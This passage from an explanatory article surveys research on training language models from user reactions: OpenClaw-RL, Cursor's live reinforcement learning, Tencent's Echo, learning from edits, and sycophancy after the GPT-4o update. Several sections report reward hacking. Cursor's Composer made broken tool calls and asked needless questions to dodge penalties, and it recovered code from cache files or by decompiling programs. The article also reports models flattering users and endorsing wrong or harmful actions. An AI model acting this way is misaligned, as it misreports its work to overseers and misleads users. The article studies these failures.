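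Copying the logged answers can't explain the improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote those answers, and when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only to copy them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the signal in a handful of conversations where the user changes the subject. In one, the user asks for an email to a teammate and then types "What is 27*4?" The signal was close to zero throughout the email, and in other cases it was sometimes slightly positive. This is reassuring, but it comes from inspecting examples rather than training a model. A stronger control would attach each complaint to a randomly chosen conversation and train on the result. If the scores still rose, the benefit would have come from something other than what the users said, perhaps from the general instruction to take guidance into account.

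The method also picked up personal taste quickly. Qwen3-4B learned to summarise for a simulated user who wanted short, casual, beginner-friendly text. After 50 interactions, it beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200, in over 95%. When the simulated user's preferences were reversed, the model adapted. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the results, with instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so the win rates measure only style.

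### Votes and hints

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps training such an agent while it is in use. A second model reads what follows each of the agent's actions, such as the user's reply or an error message from a program, and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. It also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction and, if so, condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences.

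The vote serves as an ordinary reward for the whole answer. The hint goes into the prompt, and the agent learns to predict without the hint what it would predict with it, much as in Kleine Buening and colleagues' method. The total loss is the sum of the two parts:

L = w₁ × L(votes) + w₂ × L(hints)

Both weights are 1 by default. If a message contains no correction ("thanks, looks good"), only the vote counts.

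Wang and colleagues found that vague or irrelevant hints could make training unstable by shifting the probabilities wildly. They therefore generate three hints for each message and keep the one that best preserves the agent's own top candidates for each token. They also cap the change in log-probability at 1 in either direction, so the comma in the water example would count as −1 instead of −2.3.

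The test users were simulated too. Qwen3-32B played a student who wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The homework consisted of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply suited the user three times in a row:

| | Votes and hints | Votes only | Hints only | Mem0 | Cognee |
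|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three users | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| A separate model for each user | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user and leave the model unchanged. Training a separate model for each user was no faster than taking notes, but it saves the agent from rereading the notes every time.

Hints alone were the slowest method, which is some evidence against the view that a correction is worth more than a rating. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because hints are rarer, since users can vote on every reply but correct only some. The quality of the hints also matters. In a test with a larger agent, adding randomly chosen hints to the votes gave no benefit (16.1 sessions, against 15.8 with votes alone), while adding well-chosen ones reduced the sessions needed to about 12.5.

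The advantage of hints also seems to depend on the set-up. In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reported results from an earlier version of the experiment. The simulated student's satisfaction score rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after eight training steps with both signals. With hints alone, the score was only 0.25 after eight steps but reached 0.72 after 16.

The simulated users' standards were easy to meet. An answer counted as AI-written if it contained bold text, numbered lists or boxed results, grading counted as detailed enough if it reached 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" It is unclear what the student asked for, because the prompt in the paper's appendix describes someone who wants to learn the method and must not ask for work that passes as their own. One of the agent's grading comments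 for the teacher went from "Correct answer: 189 hours." to several lines of praise with emojis, ending in "Keep up the excellent problem-solving skills!" The agent had learned this teacher's preferences, but a student reading the longer comment may not learn any more from it.

Wang and colleagues also tested harder tasks, such as using software tools, where scoring each step raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25. The feedback in those tests came from programs, so the results are not evidence about users' replies.

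### What counts as a complaint?

The instructions for OpenClaw-RL's votes count any request for a change as negative feedback, and an unrelated follow-up that gives no sign of success or failure as neutral. A user who writes "Lovely, now make it a bit shorter" would therefore produce a −1, while one who gives up and asks about dinner would probably produce a 0. Over time, this scoring could favour drafts that people don't bother to improve.

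*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used follow-ups from WildChat to label 186,000 answers on a four-step scale from rejection to satisfaction, then trained a reward model on the labels. It counted a relevant follow-up question as a good sign, because such a question suggests that the user is engaged, whereas Jin and colleagues would treat some of the same questions as attempts to get a better answer. So the user who asked how different social classes interpret a hood could teach one model that its answer was poor and another that it was good.

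Correcting a small share of labels can greatly change a reward model's preferences. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels that came from such complaints, about 0.3% of the total. Their smaller reward model then preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, up from 28.5% without the correction. But it also preferred a helpful answer for fewer harmless requests, 72.0% instead of 97.0%.

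The larger reward model did well where the model trained on hearts had done badly. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model picks the factually correct answer despite distracting differences in style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. The larger model was slightly worse than several of the eight at predicting people's preferences. These results suggest that written replies contain information about correctness that hearts lack, perhaps because users object to long answers that turn out to be wrong. But Peng and colleagues built on Qwen3, while most of the conventional models used older starting models, which may account for part of the lead.

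*Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes splitting a message into parts when it mixes several kinds of feedback. Suppose the woman writes, "His name's Jon, not John. Make it warmer. And when is Mother's Day?" The misspelled name is wrong in any version of the text, so the model should learn from it generally. Warmth is one of several acceptable options, so a separate component learns when to suggest it. The question about Mother's Day is a new request, so the model should learn nothing about the draft from it. Splitting addresses the vegan pasta recipe problem, but it relies on the model itself to sort the parts correctly.

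### Evidence from other groups

A separate group has since confirmed that rereading works for personal taste. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used rereading as a baseline on three newer models with four to nine billion parameters. A simulated user with particular tastes in writing gave feedback, and an AI judge preferred the models trained this way to the originals in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons.

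Their flight-booking test is more informative because it has right answers. The model had to predict a user's preferences from earlier choices, and training raised its accuracy from about 41% to between 62% and 74%. Hwang and colleagues improved on this a little by having the model write down guesses about the user, rate its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revise them as evidence came in. Training helped much more here than putting such guesses in the prompt without training, which raised accuracy by less than five points on average.

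Other studies test the same mechanism on feedback that doesn't come from users, and show how it can fail. In *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), the second reading of a mathematics problem included a correct solution. Performance dropped sharply when the training data changed between stages, and the gains from ordinary reinforcement learning carried over better to other tests. A deployed chatbot would constantly face such changes as new users bring new kinds of requests.

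*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) traces failures to what the model sees on the second reading. Showing it a full demonstration, including later actions it could copy, made agents perform worse than they did without training on every benchmark. A short reflection on what had happened worked best, and on one customer-service test it slightly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning (34.9% against 33.2%) with about half the computing time. This suggests that condensed hints work better than raw messages, at least for agents. A user who pastes in a finished version of the text may be giving the model something to copy without teaching it what it got wrong.

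A user's next message can also come before a mistake becomes apparent. *HINT-SD* (2026) points out that OpenClaw-RL scores each action by what happens immediately afterwards, although a planning mistake may cause trouble only several turns later. If the agent books a hotel for the wrong week, the user may say "great" and notice the error only when the flights don't match. OpenClaw-RL would then reward the booking and penalize the flight search.

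### Small models and AI judges

Nearly all these experiments used models with four to nine billion parameters, which are far weaker than the assistants that companies deploy. This could bias the results in either direction. Larger models interpret complaints better, which should improve the signal, but they also need the complaints less. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test with artificial errors, complaints helped the small model far more than the large one. As models improve, the complaints that stay useful may be those with information no model could guess, such as what happened the last time the brother asked for money. Those complaints help a model serve one person but are hard to turn into a general skill.

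A different problem is that the AI judges can't assess what happens after the user gets an answer. They can assess whether the answer follows instructions or matches a written description of someone's taste, and models trained on replies improved on both. But a judge comparing two drafts of the message to the brother has no knowledge of him and no way to find out how he took it. For advice, companionship and much personal writing, a model's win rate can therefore rise without users getting better help.

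None of these groups trained a model on real users' replies, released it to new users and measured what happened. Jin and colleagues expect large gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they trained on a fixed log. A company with its own logs could test whether training on replies helps new users. It could train one copy of its model on real follow-ups, another on the same follow-ups attached to the wrong conversations, and a third on the users' requests alone. New users would then compare the three without knowing which was which. If they preferred the first copy on kinds of tasks that the logs didn't cover, the replies would have taught it something general.

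## What has training on live coding sessions achieved?

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, comes closest to such an experiment, though without the controls. It trains models on its users' reactions, releases the new versions and measures how people respond. Coding assistants suit this approach because programmers show what they think of a suggestion by accepting, rewriting or deleting it, often within the hour. Programmers also have a reason to judge suggestions carefully, since any code they keep has to run.

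### Learning when to suggest code

Cursor first used the method on Tab, its feature that suggests edits as a programmer types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to offer one as well as what to offer. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

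0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model earns the most reward by making no suggestion whenever the chance of acceptance is below 25%.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers would welcome that, but it is mostly an improvement in timing and provides little evidence that Tab became better at writing code.

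Each update follows the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ:

∇J(θ) = E[∇log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The average E has to be taken over actions chosen by the current model, which is why on-policy data matters. Suppose 40% of a model's suggestions are long and users usually reject them, so an update cuts the share to 5%. In the old log, long suggestions still make up 40% of the examples. Training on that log again will keep reducing the share, and may suppress the few long suggestions that users want. Importance weighting can correct for the mismatch, but it adds noise. Cursor instead releases the new version and collects new user reactions to it, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in 2025.

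Other researchers can copy the software more easily than they can find enough users. The team behind RLinf, an open-source training system, rebuilt the method for another code editor. It had too few real users, according to *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), so it used an AI judge to score the suggestions instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size. But the same judge provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so the small model may only have learned to produce suggestions that this judge rates highly.

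### Retraining an agent every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Training on live sessions avoids the errors of a simulated user. Each round has five steps:

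1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards.
3. Engineers update the model's weights.
4. They run the new version on a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If it passes, they release it.

A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Even then, the rewards are noisy and the updates need large batches. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make progress harder and increase the risk of over-optimisation.

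In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without error bars, sample sizes or starting rates. Random variation is probably not the main problem, because Cursor has so many users. If half of all edits normally persist, an A/B test would need about 30,000 edits per version to detect a 2.28% rise.

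It is harder to tell whether the model improved, because persisting edits and dissatisfied follow-ups are both usage signals, the kind that live training is meant to improve. Latency is a separate measure, but it doesn't measure the quality of the code, and a quicker answer could reduce complaints without being any better.

Cursor reported no benchmark gain from the live training because it used CursorBench only to check for declines. Scores on that benchmark rose from 44.2 for Composer 1.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, according to Techzine's *Cursor launches Composer 2 with state-of-the-art coding*. But Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a different training method, which combines further pretraining on code with large-scale reinforcement learning in an imitation of Cursor's environment. The live training may also have helped, but Cursor has not separated its effect from that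 of the other training.

### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer learned two ways to keep its reward up without helping the user. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

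A broken call can score better than an honest attempt. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, a model with a 30% chance of success averages −0.4 when it tries and 0 when it makes a broken call. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Tab also gets zero reward when it makes no suggestion, but deliberately. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas someone who has asked Composer to fix a bug is still waiting for an answer.

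The second hack was subtler because it resembled something Cursor wants the agent to do, which is to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The reward function did not discourage further questions, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

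Avoiding risky edits can also raise the share of edits that users keep, one of the figures in Cursor's A/B test. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy edits and 20 hard ones, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the hard ones, or 80 in total. If the agent replaces five of the hard edits with questions, users keep 78 of the remaining 95, or 82.1%. That is a relative rise of 2.6%, slightly more than Cursor reported, although no edit has improved. Cursor has not said whether the test came before or after the fix, and its test results don't include how often each version made an edit.

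### Do users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacks easier to catch, because real users are trying to finish their work and are less forgiving than a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while a hack in a live session shows developers a problem to fix.

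Cursor's examples support this only partly. Its engineers noticed from the edit rate that the model was asking too many questions, but they don't say how they discovered the broken tool calls. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both hacks worked because it didn't. Similarly, at Meta, the rate of heart reactions rose while the chatbot was saying goodbye to people who didn't intend to leave.

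Developers can catch hacks in simulated training too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026, describes tasks in which the agent had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case, the model recovered the outline of a missing function from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the code its solution was supposed to use. Cursor found both hacks with automated monitoring tools, without relying on user complaints.

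*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports on 14 candidate models in four rounds of A/B tests. After the second round, GitHub's team concluded that a model could match the existing one on benchmarks, show no problems in the live metrics, and still not be ready for release. The team later added another benchmark.

Live users help catch reward hacks if the developer tracks measures outside the reward, as Cursor did with the edit rate. Users must also be able to notice the fault. A programmer will quickly be annoyed by a pointless question, but might keep code with a security hole for months.

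### Hints for Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 also learned from written hints. A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it's hard to tell from one reward at the end which step went wrong. If the agent tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message and then completes the task with hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward.

Cursor's solution is to insert a hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. It then uses self-distillation, which other researchers have applied to users' follow-ups, to train the model to make the choice it would make if it saw the hint. Cursor writes the hints itself and applies the training only to the faulty step. It has used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, so the method can be used for qualities that a test doesn't check.

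Cursor hasn't published a comparison of training with and without hints. Independent tests confirm that Composer 2.5 is a strong coding model. *The Batch* reports in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that it scored 63 on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. But Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor, so we can't tell from the score how much hints or live users contributed.

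Deployment can guide training even if users' reactions are never used as rewards. An account of a Cursor talk (AI Engineer, 2026) describes an outer loop in which user feedback and A/B tests show what a model does badly. Engineers then build harder training problems and better tests around those weaknesses, and the model trains on them in an inner loop. Because the feedback is only used to find weaknesses, the model isn't rewarded for flattering users. But this method works best when engineers can turn a weakness into a task with a reliable score.

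### What SpaceXAI has disclosed

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has disclosed using Cursor data on a much larger scale. In July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with Cursor. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, covering how developers work and how agents interact with code and software tools. SpaceXAI added anonymised records of Cursor users' work when it developed Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6.

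SpaceXAI evidently values the data highly. Its parent company, SpaceX, announced plans in April to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), though the price also covers Cursor's business and staff. But a model can learn from a record of someone's work without using that person's reactions as a reward. Cursor says the reinforcement learning for Grok 4.5 used specially designed problems whose solutions could be verified. The disclosures are therefore evidence that a large laboratory trains on usage data, but much weaker evidence about feedback from that usage.

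An old copy of Cursor's code accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Any company that trains on live sessions has to make sure they don't contain its test questions.

### Training on what users leave behind

Researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, trained a model on the code that programmers eventually wrote (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Echo*). When the model makes a suggestion, software records the code before and after the cursor and tracks the text between them. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the software saves that text. A language model trims it to the length of a useful suggestion, and filters remove faulty code and passwords. The coding model then learns to produce this text from the original context. Even a rejected suggestion therefore provides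 an example of what the programmer wanted.

With 50,000 such examples and five months of adjustments, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. External users accepted 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for a model trained without these examples. They had different projects and coding styles, so the model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's staff. The share of code written by the AI rose less, from 36.05% to 40.58%. As with Tab, part of the improvement may come from better timing, since some examples taught the model to suggest nothing.

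Dong and colleagues didn't train a control model on the same amount of ordinary code from the same programmers. At eBay, such a control showed that shoppers' ratings had added nothing. Tencent's result shows that recent work by real users is good training material, but not how much the users' corrections mattered.

In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports that its new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that users accepted and kept 20% more characters. The second measure is harder to raise with short, obvious suggestions. For a related feature that suggests edits, GitHub used rewards from an automatic grader, which let it train on code that no user had reacted to. Comparing a grader with users' reactions on the same model would show whether the reactions are worth collecting.

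### Does a kept sentence mean a good sentence?

Programmers can run their code, so code that survives has usually passed some check besides the programmer's opinion. But Dong and colleagues warn that surviving code may still be a compromise, such as a quick fix that someone meant to replace. They leave creative and subjective work, where no single answer is correct, to future research.

Live coding data is still relevant to that work because much of what programmers want from an assistant can't be tested either. A program can pass every test and still be hard to read or do something the user didn't ask for. If live training improves code in these ways, it might also help with writing. But the user keeping the assistant's output is weaker evidence of quality for prose than for code. Bad code often breaks, so the programmer goes back and changes it, whereas a clumsy sentence in a text message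 stays there however badly the brother takes it. The woman who sends the message might also keep a stiff paragraph because rewriting it is too much trouble.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse how such half-hearted editing affects training. A developer can train a model to imitate the edited text, or use DPO to teach it to prefer the edited text to the original draft. A third option is to treat the amount of editing as a cost and reduce it through reinforcement learning. For a given request, their theory gives this limit on how far edited drafts are from ideal ones:

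distance after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

The distance compares two probability distributions over possible texts and runs from 0 to 1. γ is the lowest chance that a user will turn a draft into the best answer. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8 and γ is 0.5, editing brings them to 0.4 or less. If γ is 0.1, the distance is guaranteed to fall only to 0.72. A model that imitates the edited text keeps the remaining distance, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. DPO can do better in theory, because it depends more on edits going in the right direction than on their being complete.

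To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on edits to 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The editor was another language model with hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" or "brief". A thorough editor applied all its preferences, while a partial editor applied only some of them each time. Every trained model then wrote for a thorough editor. The table shows the average amount of editing its drafts needed, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better:

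| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring it to the draft (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

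Imitation worked well for summaries when the edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did better with partial edits, though after training on thorough edits to summaries it did worse than no training. Combining imitation and DPO was by far the best method for summaries, but not for emails. The method in the last row tests the trained models on the user and gradually shifts towards the one whose output needs the least editing. It was never the best method, but it avoided the worst failures. The main pattern held when a different language model acted as the editor at test time.

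The experiment shows that a model can learn preferences about style and format from edits alone. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), which supplied the two writing tasks, also used a language model, GPT-4, as the editor. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to later work. Their partial editor kept trying to satisfy at least some of its preferences, which many people would not do. A real user might send a mediocre draft unchanged, which would count as a perfect score, or abandon it and write their own.

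The amount of editing is also a poor guide to how serious a fault was. If the draft to the brother reads "I can lend you the money" and the woman changes "can" to "can't", she reverses the message by editing one word. Softening the greeting and sign-off would count as a bigger correction because it changes more words.

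## Does training for satisfaction produce flattery?

Unlike programmers, people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may never discover that its answer was bad, and they may enjoy hearing that they were right. A model trained on their reactions could therefore learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic.

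### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

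The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a user shares a weak business plan, and the main reward scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. The click reward shifts the balance 0.25 points towards flattery, and two other changes each shift it another 0.1. None of the three would reverse the order alone, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.05.

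OpenAI is cautious about attributing the failure to users' ratings. In its early assessment, each change "may have played a part". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. But it also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so their use alone can't explain why this update went wrong. Neither post gives results for a version trained without the new reward, which would show how much the clicks contributed.

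The warning signs before the release came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Results from the automated tests in OpenAI's launch process looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it.

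The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and usage. If a model has learned to flatter people into clicking thumbs-up, those clicks will also count in its favour when the company decides whether to release it.

OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, can block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early. In the shorter post, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose between several default personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users.

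Users' reactions also helped expose the problem, because OpenAI was monitoring user feedback over the weekend when it reversed its decision. Perhaps people like flattery in a single answer but find it grating after a few days. That would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### Do people prefer to be told they are right?

Long before this update, researchers suspected that human ratings encouraged flattery. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and then looked for its source in existing human preference data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. This bias can therefore come from conventional preference data as well as from user clicks.

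The most detailed experiments on personal advice come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared 11 models with people. Cheng and colleagues' preprint (2025) lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models (three from Meta's Llama family, two from Mistral, and one each from DeepSeek and Qwen). Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

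The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, averaged over three sets of prompts. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models. The models' rate was about 87% if that means percentage points, as the chart's labels suggest, or about 58% if it means a relative increase. These rates exclude answers that took no explicit position, which a typical model gave most of the time.

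In another set, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top Reddit reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o answered, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", The Decoder reports. The human approval rate for these posts is 0% because the researchers selected only posts where the community had judged against the writer. Different people would probably have excused some of the writers, though Cheng and colleagues found that the result held when they used crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline.

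The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. On average, the models endorsed 47% of the actions on which they took a position.

Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit and read a reply saying they were either right or wrong. One of these experiments varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the last experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

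The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after approval than after disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7 (0 to 7 for trust):

| | Written reply, tone varied | Written reply, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
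| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair the relationship covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. If the woman with the brother asks whether she was too harsh last time, a chatbot that simply reassures her may get a thumbs-up and make an apology less likely.

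People had a moderate preference for approval. In the live chat, they rated the approving chatbot 0.46 points higher for quality. This was a rise of 9%, so the chatbot that called their behaviour morally unacceptable still scored about 5 out of 7. The published confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the disapproving one about 59% of the time.

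The comparison is also weaker evidence about flattery than it seems, because the alternative was condemnation. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody had established that the participant was in the wrong, so some of the people the chatbot reassured may have behaved well, and some of those it condemned may have had good reason to rate it poorly. It is still unclear how people would rate a tactful reply that pointed out one mistake. It is also unclear whether they would return in practice, since Cheng and colleagues only asked about their intentions.

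### How training amplifies a slight preference

If 59% of raters favour agreement, one might expect training to produce a model that agrees slightly too often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why the effect can be much larger. They start from the usual goal of raising the reward without drifting too far from the original model π₀. The ideal solution gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability:

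π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β is the strength of the optimisation. A higher β means a weaker penalty for drifting.

Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and all agreeing answers get one reward while all correcting answers get another. If raters pick the agreeing answer 59% of the time, a standard reward model learns to score agreeing answers higher by log(0.59/0.41) ≈ 0.36. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.36β). With the same rater preference, the share of agreeing answers rises from 20% to 26% when β is 1, to 61% when β is 5 and to 90% when β is 10.

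When rewards vary within each group, the calculation needs averages. Let p₁ and p₀ be the original shares of agreeing and correcting answers, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(βr) in each group. After training, the share of agreeing answers is p₁m₁/Z, with Z = p₁m₁ + p₀m₀. Subtracting the original share p₁ gives:

change in agreement = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The product p₁p₀ is tiny when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer. In the example, if the model agreed with the false belief only 0.1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to 0.6%. Amplification is therefore most dangerous where the model often gives both kinds of answer, which probably includes much personal advice.

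A dislike of obvious flattery offers less protection than one might hope. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which assistants that rarely challenged mistaken premises seemed less trustworthy. They also prove that raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when its average reward is lower than correction's, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are gushing and win 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is 0.09 below a correction's.

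Very light training would make this model slightly less sycophantic. But with β at 5, agreement rises from 20% to 63% under the formula. Gushing answers almost disappear, while tactful agreement becomes much more common. Users who penalize only obvious flattery may therefore train a model to flatter them more skilfully.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with three public reward models. The factual answers scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30–40% of them.

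The researchers then tried best-of-n selection. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from, which is more independent evidence. The reward scores may partly reflect style, because the instruction to agree produced more encouraging answers than the instruction to correct.

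Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since an independent annotator may not share the user's mistaken belief. They didn't test this, but it is the paper's most important idea for usage feedback, because every thumbs-up in ChatGPT comes from the person who asked. An experiment could test the conjecture by having users and strangers rate the same answers and training one model on each set of ratings.

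### Sycophancy without users' ratings

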